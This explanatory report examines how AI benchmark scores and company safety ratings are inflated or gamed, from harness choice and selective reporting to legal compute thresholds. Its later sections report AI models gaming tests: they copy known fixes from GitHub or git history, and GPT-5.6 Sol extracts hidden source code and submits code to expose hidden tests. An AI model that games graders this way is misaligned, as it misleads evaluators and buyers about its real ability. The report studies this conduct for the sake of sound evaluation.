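### Choosing a favourable harness

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features decide which information the model keeps available during a long task, since it can only take in a limited amount of text at once. Both results came out on the same day, so the 37-point gap doesn't measure progress over time.

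The gap need not be gaming either. If OpenAI's customers get the same features, 99.9% may be the better guide to what they are buying. It would be gaming if the harness contained hints about these particular puzzles, or if OpenAI compared its 99.9% with rivals' scores on the standard harness. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, but it publishes both scores, which lets readers see how much the harness matters.

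Company announcements often don't make clear how the models were tested. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the benchmark tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with their new models in early September 2026. On a test called AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie infers that the companies must have used different harnesses, tools, budgets, scoring methods or versions of the test.

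Meta gave Anthropic's model almost twice the score that Anthropic did, so companies favoring their own products can't fully explain the difference. But a gap that large lets developers choose a favorable comparison. A developer whose model scores 45% could appear well ahead of Claude Opus 5 or behind it, depending on which published figure it prints alongside.

The developer can also put more work into its own model's harness than into anyone else's. It may try many prompts and give its model the longest thinking time, while testing rivals once with the default settings. Every score could be accurate, but the differences between them would partly reflect the extra effort. Harness work alone can make a large difference. In an older example that Marie cites, the researchers behind a coding tool called SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

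Not every inflated score is the developer's doing, because models themselves sometimes exploit graders.

### Reporting only the good results

Suppose two developers test equally good models on the same 20 benchmarks. By luck, each model will lead on about ten. If each developer publishes only the results where its own model led, both can accurately report that their model won every benchmark shown. A crude test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no clear sign that frontier labs do this.

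A developer also chooses where its rivals' scores come from. Marie noticed that OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra repeats whole rows from Anthropic's announcement, and that Google took a score for Claude Opus 5 from the same announcement. Copying a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, and may be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But a table that combines several experiments can look like a single experiment. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the four companies reported 67.4%, 73.7%, 75.4% and 74.1% for their new models. The last three are so close that a small difference in test conditions could change their order.

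### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. One of the versions it had tested privately took second place on the Arena, but that version wasn't the one people could download. Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat model, but readers who saw only the ranking would have assumed it was the released model. Willison describes LMArena's statement about this as a "pseudo-apology".

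In best-of-N selection, the developer at least releases the version that won. With Llama 4, customers who chose the model because of its rank got a different version from the one that had earned it. The switch also weakens LMArena's assurance that it publishes scores only for released models. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use.

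Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, publicly denied this and said the company would never do it. He said the uneven quality users had noticed came from early problems in the software that ran the models.

*The Benchmark Trap* recounts a January 2026 interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If five versions each do best on a different test, a table of the best scores shows results that no single version achieved.

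LeCun's account doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because Meta could have mixed versions without training any of them on test questions. LeCun's statement is strong evidence of selective reporting because he had held a senior position at Meta, although he had left by then. He gave no figures, so his statement doesn't show how much the selection added to each score. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the manipulation as admitted, which fairly describes what LeCun said, but Meta itself hasn't confirmed it.

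### Influence over the benchmark and early access

A developer can also gain an advantage from the data a benchmark sends it. The Arena sends each user's question to the companies whose models will answer it, and a company that runs its own model can keep every question it receives. Others can ask LMArena for 20% of the data from battles involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them.

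Private testing increases the share of the questions a developer receives. Cohere raised its share from 5.9% to 19.4% by running three versions at once instead of one. A developer that tests 27 versions therefore gets more chances at a lucky score and more data to train on.

Developers also get more data when the Arena shows their models more often. On its busiest day, one Google model appeared in 34.2% of the battles the researchers sampled, and one OpenAI model in 34.0%. Reka's highest daily share was 3.3%. These are rough estimates from samples of at least 100 battles a day. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible reason, but the developers that are already ahead still get the most data.

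The two sides also disagreed about how much of the Arena's data goes to open models. LMArena said the share was 40.9% and that the researchers had wrongly put it at 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the researchers' figure to 38.6%, so most of the disagreement is about definitions.

The Arena can also affect rankings by taking models out of battles. By spring 2025, 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, four models compete first mainly on one type of task and then mainly on another. Model D is bad at the first type but usually beats models B and C at the second. If D leaves halfway through, its score never recovers, and B and C rank higher than they should. On the Arena, nearly 90% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones were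 inactive or retired. This difference is modest, and Singh and colleagues present no evidence that any developer asked for a rival's removal.

The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write extremely hard problems for the FrontierMath benchmark, and OpenAI paid for the work. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, the two agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then used o3's FrontierMath score to advertise the model. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems and solutions.

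*The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in arguing that behaviour of this kind "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the problems, and somebody has to pay for expensive benchmarks. But a developer can keep such a promise and still benefit from seeing the problems. It can use them to choose between versions of a model, which is best-of-N selection again, or it can commission practice problems on the same branches of mathematics.

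The secrecy did separate harm, because readers who saw the o3 score in December 2024 had no reason to ask what access OpenAI had, and other developers couldn't ask for the same. The held-out set can still be used to check whether access helped. It probably did if a model scores much higher on the problems OpenAI had seen than on equally hard ones it hadn't, and it probably didn't help much if the two scores are about the same.

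## How much of a reported gain is due to gaming?

An outsider can see a model's score but not what the score would have been without gaming. For FrontierMath, a model's results on the problems that OpenAI never saw could be used to estimate it. Most benchmarks have no such problems, so researchers have to construct a comparison. They have written fresh tests, given every model the same practice, compared the benchmarks that developers advertise with the ones developers ignore, and checked test questions one by one. Coding agents can now search for answers while they work, so researchers also have to watch what a model does during the test.

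### Writing a fresh test

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took this idea from a 2019 study that built new versions of two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They applied it to GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, by having people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model.

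A lower score on a new test may only mean that the new test is harder, and much of the work went into ruling this out. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K, and so can't include it, did about equally well on both sets.

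Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models of the time scored about the same. Several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did substantially worse. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation, but that likelihood explained only about a third of the variation in the drops.

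Even the models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2 fell by 6% but still solved more than half of them. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone, and think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the answers.

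A fresh test of this kind can't detect whether a model was drilled on thousands of similar problems, because the new problems are written to resemble the old ones and such a model will do well on both sets.

### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect of practice by giving all models more of it. The study used 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material to their basic training data. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones led by 7 points on the knowledge test MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

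Then they gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples before testing on GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also gave the extra training only to copies of the older models. The copies gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' original lead.

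Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned the multiple-choice format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which possible answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Tested this way, newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the models to choose one, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Memorised answers should have helped with either format, so the lead probably came from being better at multiple choice.

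These results are easy to overstate. A model that scores 19 points higher on maths problems still solves more of them, however it learned to. Giving an older model the same practice shows how little training it needed to catch up, but doesn't show that the newer model's ability was fake. MMLU is a clearer case of distortion, because it is supposed to measure knowledge and the newer models' lead nearly vanished when the questions came without answer options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such training as misconduct.

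It can still mislead people who compare developers or measure progress. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families did about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The apparent progress since November 2023 shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The models tested were from 2024 or earlier and had at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the same fraction may not apply to today's much larger models.

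### Comparing advertised benchmarks with the rest

Developers have most to gain from gaming the benchmarks they advertise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the study that found no statistically significant sign of this, used a model that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

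The researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had publicly reported a result on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. That left 9 optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with 10 others. Capability estimates from the optimized-for group were 0.12 units higher on average.

To see whether chance could explain this gap, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two groups at random. The share of random splits with a gap at least as large (the p-value) averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to fix the scale. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

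But 0.12 units isn't negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* equates it with a sixth of a year of progress, or about nine weeks, which fits the faster pace it finds since April 2024. At its main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the gap is about eleven weeks. It is also nearly as large as the difference between OpenAI's o3 (2.51) and GPT-5 (2.65), and the ten best models were all within about 0.2 units of each other.

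The p-values also show roughly how large a gap the test could have detected. If the gaps from random splits follow a normal distribution and only gaps in the expected direction count, an average p-value of 0.22 implies a standard deviation of about 0.155 units. A gap would then have to reach 0.26 units, or nearly six months of progress, to be significant. If the true gap were 0.12 units, a test like this would miss it about four times in five. The study is therefore decent evidence against an average distortion of a year or so, but it provides little evidence for or against a distortion of two or three months.

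Some kinds of gaming would escape even a much larger test of this design:

- Practice that helps on every benchmark, such as drilling on multiple-choice questions, raises both estimates and leaves no gap.
- One developer's heavy gaming can disappear in an average over many developers.
- A developer may train for a benchmark and then not report the result, so the benchmark counts as unadvertised.

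The gap could also arise without gaming, because developers may advertise the benchmarks that suit their models. Google DeepMind, one of the companies under suspicion, had a stake in the answer, and it paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. However, the researchers published their code.

### Checking the test questions

Comparing scores can't show whether the questions were any good. SWE-bench gives a model real bugs from public software projects to fix, then checks the fixes with tests the model hasn't seen. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that programmers had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

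OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task could be passed only by writing a function named "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.

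The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could honestly pass those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

Faults like these lower scores, whereas contamination raises them. OpenAI tested for contamination separately by having GPT-5 try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorized answers. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of it, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

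The two problems also interact. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that requires an unstated function name, while a good programmer would fail it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks were worth 6.2 points. Some may have been lucky guesses, and memory may also have helped with other tasks, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much contamination raised the score. The audit didn't measure what the models would have scored without the memorised fixes, so this evidence doesn't fully support OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in ability. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

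OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent check of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

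Some broken tasks must be passable, because no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. OpenAI's engineers thought that tests lenient enough to pass an incomplete fix were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A model can also pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or finding the original fix.

Better evidence from a later repair of the benchmark suggests that its faults lower scores more often than they raise them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Classified by main fault, 403 of these had problems that can make a correct solution fail, such as unstated requirements or a faulty grading program, and only 56 had problems that make a task too easy. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks without internet access, so the faulty tasks had probably caused the benchmark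 to understate the ability of the best models.

### Looking up the answers during the test

Jain, at the AI coding tools company Cursor, reported in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when testers limited its internet access. That is a fall of 14.1 percentage points, or 16% of the original score. Geeky Gadgets reported it as a 14% fall and credited Better Stack instead of Cursor.

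Jain also removed each project's git history, the record of changes made to its code. In some tasks this history included the later fix, so a model could read the answer without going online. The 14.1 points are the combined effect of removing the history and restricting internet access.

Counting copied answers greatly exaggerates how much a score depends on copying. An AI auditor read the records of all 731 attempts and concluded that Opus 4.8 had copied the known fix in 63% of its successes. Those successes would account for about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points when it could no longer copy. If the lost points all came from copied fixes, the model could have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a leading model that copied fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed.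 With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

Blocking the internet might also lower the score of a model that uses it only to read documentation. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, so this probably isn't the main reason scores fell. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, which gives it a reason to discredit public ones. But its result is more believable because its own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

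Jain's figures can also be used to estimate how much of a reported gain came from answer-hunting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points more than Opus 4.6 under the usual conditions, with both at their highest effort setting. Under the restrictions, it scored only 6.0 points more. The difference of about 9 points is only a tenth of the newer model's 91% score, but it makes up about 60% of the apparent improvement between the two models, and it came from conditions that let the newer one find the answers.

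The size of the effect varies with the developer and the testers' instructions. GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 to 3.4 points on the same test. Telling models to keep working without stopping made them look for the answers more often. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites reports of models reading fixes from git history on several other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason before OpenAI's audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

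### One model, three results

Testers who catch a model cheating still have to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it submitted code designed to expose the hidden tests.

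| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts, because each rule assumes something different about how Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed, which is too harsh if it cheated on tasks it could do, while counting it as success assumes that Sol would always have succeeded. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats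 on software tests more than any model before it*.

The scoring rule also changes Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol isn't far ahead of the best existing models.

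### Why rankings can survive inflated scores

Inflated scores put two models in the wrong order only if the difference in their inflation is larger than the real difference between them. Jain's results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual show both possibilities:

| Model and effort setting | Usual score | Restricted score | Usual rank | Restricted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
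| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 74.2% | 18 | 15 |

The same seven entries fill the top seven places in both rankings, because they started far enough ahead to stay there after losing points. The other eleven started within about 4 points of each other, but their inflation ranged from 0.3 to 7.5 points, so many of them changed places. The inflated scores would have been good enough for a buyer who only wanted one of the best models, but they would have misled a buyer choosing between Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.6.

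Close rankings can also change without any gaming. Developers reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran both models in the same simple harness for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% while Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. GPT-5.4 scored about 4 points higher in OpenAI's own harness, so at least part of its shortfall was due to the test setup. Opus 4.6 scored higher than its developer had reported, which is hard to explain by gaming.

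The largest measured distortions come from tests whose answers a model can look up, or whose format some developers have practised much more than others. The average gap between advertised and unadvertised benchmarks is small enough to be due to chance, but that comparison used results from 2025 or earlier, before Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Gaming matters more to forecasters than to buyers who only need a good model, because forecasters extrapolate from the gain between one model and the next. If newer models are better at finding the answers, that gain can be mostly inflation even when the ranking is right.

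## How do companies respond to safety ratings and legal thresholds?

Some publishers grade AI companies as well as their models, and some laws apply only to companies or models above a certain size. This can give a company a reason to raise its grade or stay below the size threshold without changing much else. Its response depends partly on whether it gains from every extra point or only from being on the right side of a cutoff.

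### Why cutoffs concentrate gaming

Suppose four AI companies deserve safety scores of 50, 57, 59 and 65 out of 100. Each can add g points by gaming the rating, at a cost of g²/2 million dollars. If every extra point brings in $2 million of business, each company keeps adding points until the next one would cost more than $2 million, which happens at g = 2. All four scores end up 2 points too high, and the ranking stays the same.

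Now suppose customers only care whether a company has reached 60, and reaching it is worth $8 million. The company at 59 can get there for $0.5 million and the one at 57 for $4.5 million, so both do. The company at 50 doesn't try because it would have to spend $50 million, and the company at 65 is already above the cutoff. Gaming is worthwhile only for companies within 4 points below the cutoff, because gaining 4 points costs 4²/2 = $8 million.

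The published scores are now 50, 60, 60 and 65. There is less gaming in total than before, but a customer can't tell the companies that deserved 57 and 59 from one that deserved 60. If many companies game their scores up to 60, scores will cluster at or just above 60, with a gap just below it. Economists call this bunching. It shows that companies respond to the cutoff, but not whether they do so by gaming, because a company at 57 could also earn its last 3 points honestly.

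### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathers public documents and the companies' survey answers. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, and each chooses how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages their grades within each domain and then across domains, counting a C as 2.0, a C+ as 2.3 and a B- as 2.7.

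| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Previous grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

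The underlying score rises with every improvement, but the letter grades add cutoffs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart. OpenAI needed only another 0.02 to match Anthropic's C+. It could have gained that by scoring 0.12 higher in one of the six domains, which is less than half the distance between two neighbouring grades. There is no sign of companies bunching just above the cutoffs, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all finished just below one. Aiming for a cutoff would also be hard because a company can't know how the experts will weigh the evidence.

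A company can improve its grade a little by answering the survey, because taking part is itself an indicator. Five companies answered for the December 2025 edition, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. Five also answered in July 2026, but xAI was no longer among them. Taking part doesn't seem to count for much, since Z.ai answered and got a D for information sharing, the same grade as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

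Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These shifts are partly due to changes in the Index, which added a new expert and indicators for safety incidents and military use.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued or expanded safety frameworks, which describe how a company will handle dangerous capabilities. All except xAI also weakened or dropped an important commitment, their pledge to pause development when danger approached. European and American laws were about to require such frameworks anyway, so the increase in disclosure doesn't show that the companies were gaming the Index.

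The experts also seem to have given companies little credit just for publishing a framework. They found that nothing in xAI's procedures connects a worrying test result to a decision about releasing the model, and gave its framework a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, got a D-.

The Institute says it can't check what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. A company could therefore raise its grade by describing a practice it doesn't follow. Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable on paper, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement. The experts caught this discrepancy because the dispute was public. Nobody outside a company would notice if it quietly skipped an internal test.

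A low grade may also partly reflect disagreement about what counts as safety. One indicator gives credit for endorsing a policy proposal to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Mistral, which came last, said the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Another indicator covers whether companies stop people from removing safeguards, which Mistral can't do because it lets people download and modify its models. But Mistral could still publish a full safety framework, which is one of the Institute's main recommendations for the company.

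### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rates companies more mechanically. It gives each of 13 companies one point for each of 100 facts it discloses, such as how much energy it used to train its main model. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent each company its provisional score and invited it to respond. Final scores were 9.71 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

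Some of those gains came from correcting the researchers' mistakes and others from new disclosures. A company that publishes a fact just to gain a point isn't gaming this index, because the index measures disclosure. Gaming it would mean publishing something that fits the wording of a criterion but gives readers no information. Earlier editions made this easy by giving a point for almost any clear description of a model's capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". To get the point in the 2025 edition, a developer has to name the capabilities it specifically trained for.

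Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) reports that companies' average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, largely because they published new information in reports for the index. Each company did so on an average of 16.6 indicators. Companies' share of the points for computing power rose from 17% to 51%. AI21 Labs' overall score rose from 25 to 75, while OpenAI's rose from 48 to 49.

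The companies became more open, but this doesn't show that they changed how they build AI. A company can disclose its energy use without reducing it. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data, which was presumably already true. The index isn't presented as a measure of responsible conduct, but someone who read it that way would have seen a 21-point improvement that might have come entirely from disclosure.

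In 2025 the average fell to 40.69, but growing secrecy doesn't explain the whole fall. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and many of the others became stricter. Four newly added companies scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for about half of the fall.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

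Declining to take part can be the easiest way to avoid a bad score. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies in 2025. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers scored another six from public information because those companies were too important to leave out. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. Readers who see that xAI scored 14 may not wonder what Apple would have scored.

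Five large companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, they treat a graded rating as if it had a cutoff and stop trying to improve once they are safely above the bottom. But they may also share other reasons for disclosing little. Several developers face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and companies that spend billions on computing power may want to hide the details from competitors.

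### Safety scores that rise with ability

Companies also cite their models' scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured 70.8% of it. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

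| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

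The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved much like two more ability tests. A developer could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They say that developers including Google DeepMind often cited a question-answering part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

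A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. But the score is then no evidence that a company's safety work achieved anything. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have one.

On MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, more capable models tended to do worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may also judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 knows enough to help someone design a weapon. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, scores models on how much of each task they complete, so a model that tries and fails can do as well as one that refuses.

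*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, it was the worst at recognising harmless records. It is normal for benchmarks that test different things to disagree, but a developer reporting a single "safety score" could easily choose the result that makes its model look very safe over one that makes it look quite unsafe.

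R-Judge's main score also rewards a model that doesn't judge at all. The score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π/(1 + π).

On R-Judge, π is 0.527, so a model that always gives that same answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models tested scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. The constant answer would score only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records. Wang and colleagues don't claim that any developer has exploited this.

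### Staying below a legal threshold

Lawmakers often want a rule that applies before anyone knows how dangerous a model is, so several have based theirs on the amount of computation used to train it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Illinois also uses compute and revenue in SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute lists among state laws that are in force or due to take effect.

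A developer that had planned to use 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations could stop 3% early, finish at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and have a model that was almost as good. It could also train a smaller model and use more computation on each answer, because computation spent on answering users doesn't count. Or it could train a model on a larger model's answers. To prevent this, the EU Act counts the computation used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, but a regulator would have to find out about that computation.

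The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Developers therefore gain less by keeping a model just below the threshold.

A company with revenue near $500 million could stay below the revenue limit by delaying some sales from December to January, or by letting an independent company sell its model. California makes the second option harder by counting affiliates' revenue. A new company that has raised billions from investors but has almost no customers can stay below the limit without trying. The largest developers can't realistically get below it. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is more than a hundred times California's limit.

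There seems to be no published evidence that an AI developer has held down its training compute or revenue to avoid these laws, and such evidence would be hard to find. An economist would look for models bunched just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, but of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for their final training run. The companies thought to use the most compute were the most secretive. An outside estimate that could be wrong by 50% can't distinguish a model trained with 0.99 × 10²⁵ operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵. Some developers will also end up below a threshold without gaming it, because they found a way to train with less compute.

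### Cars designed around a fuel-economy cutoff

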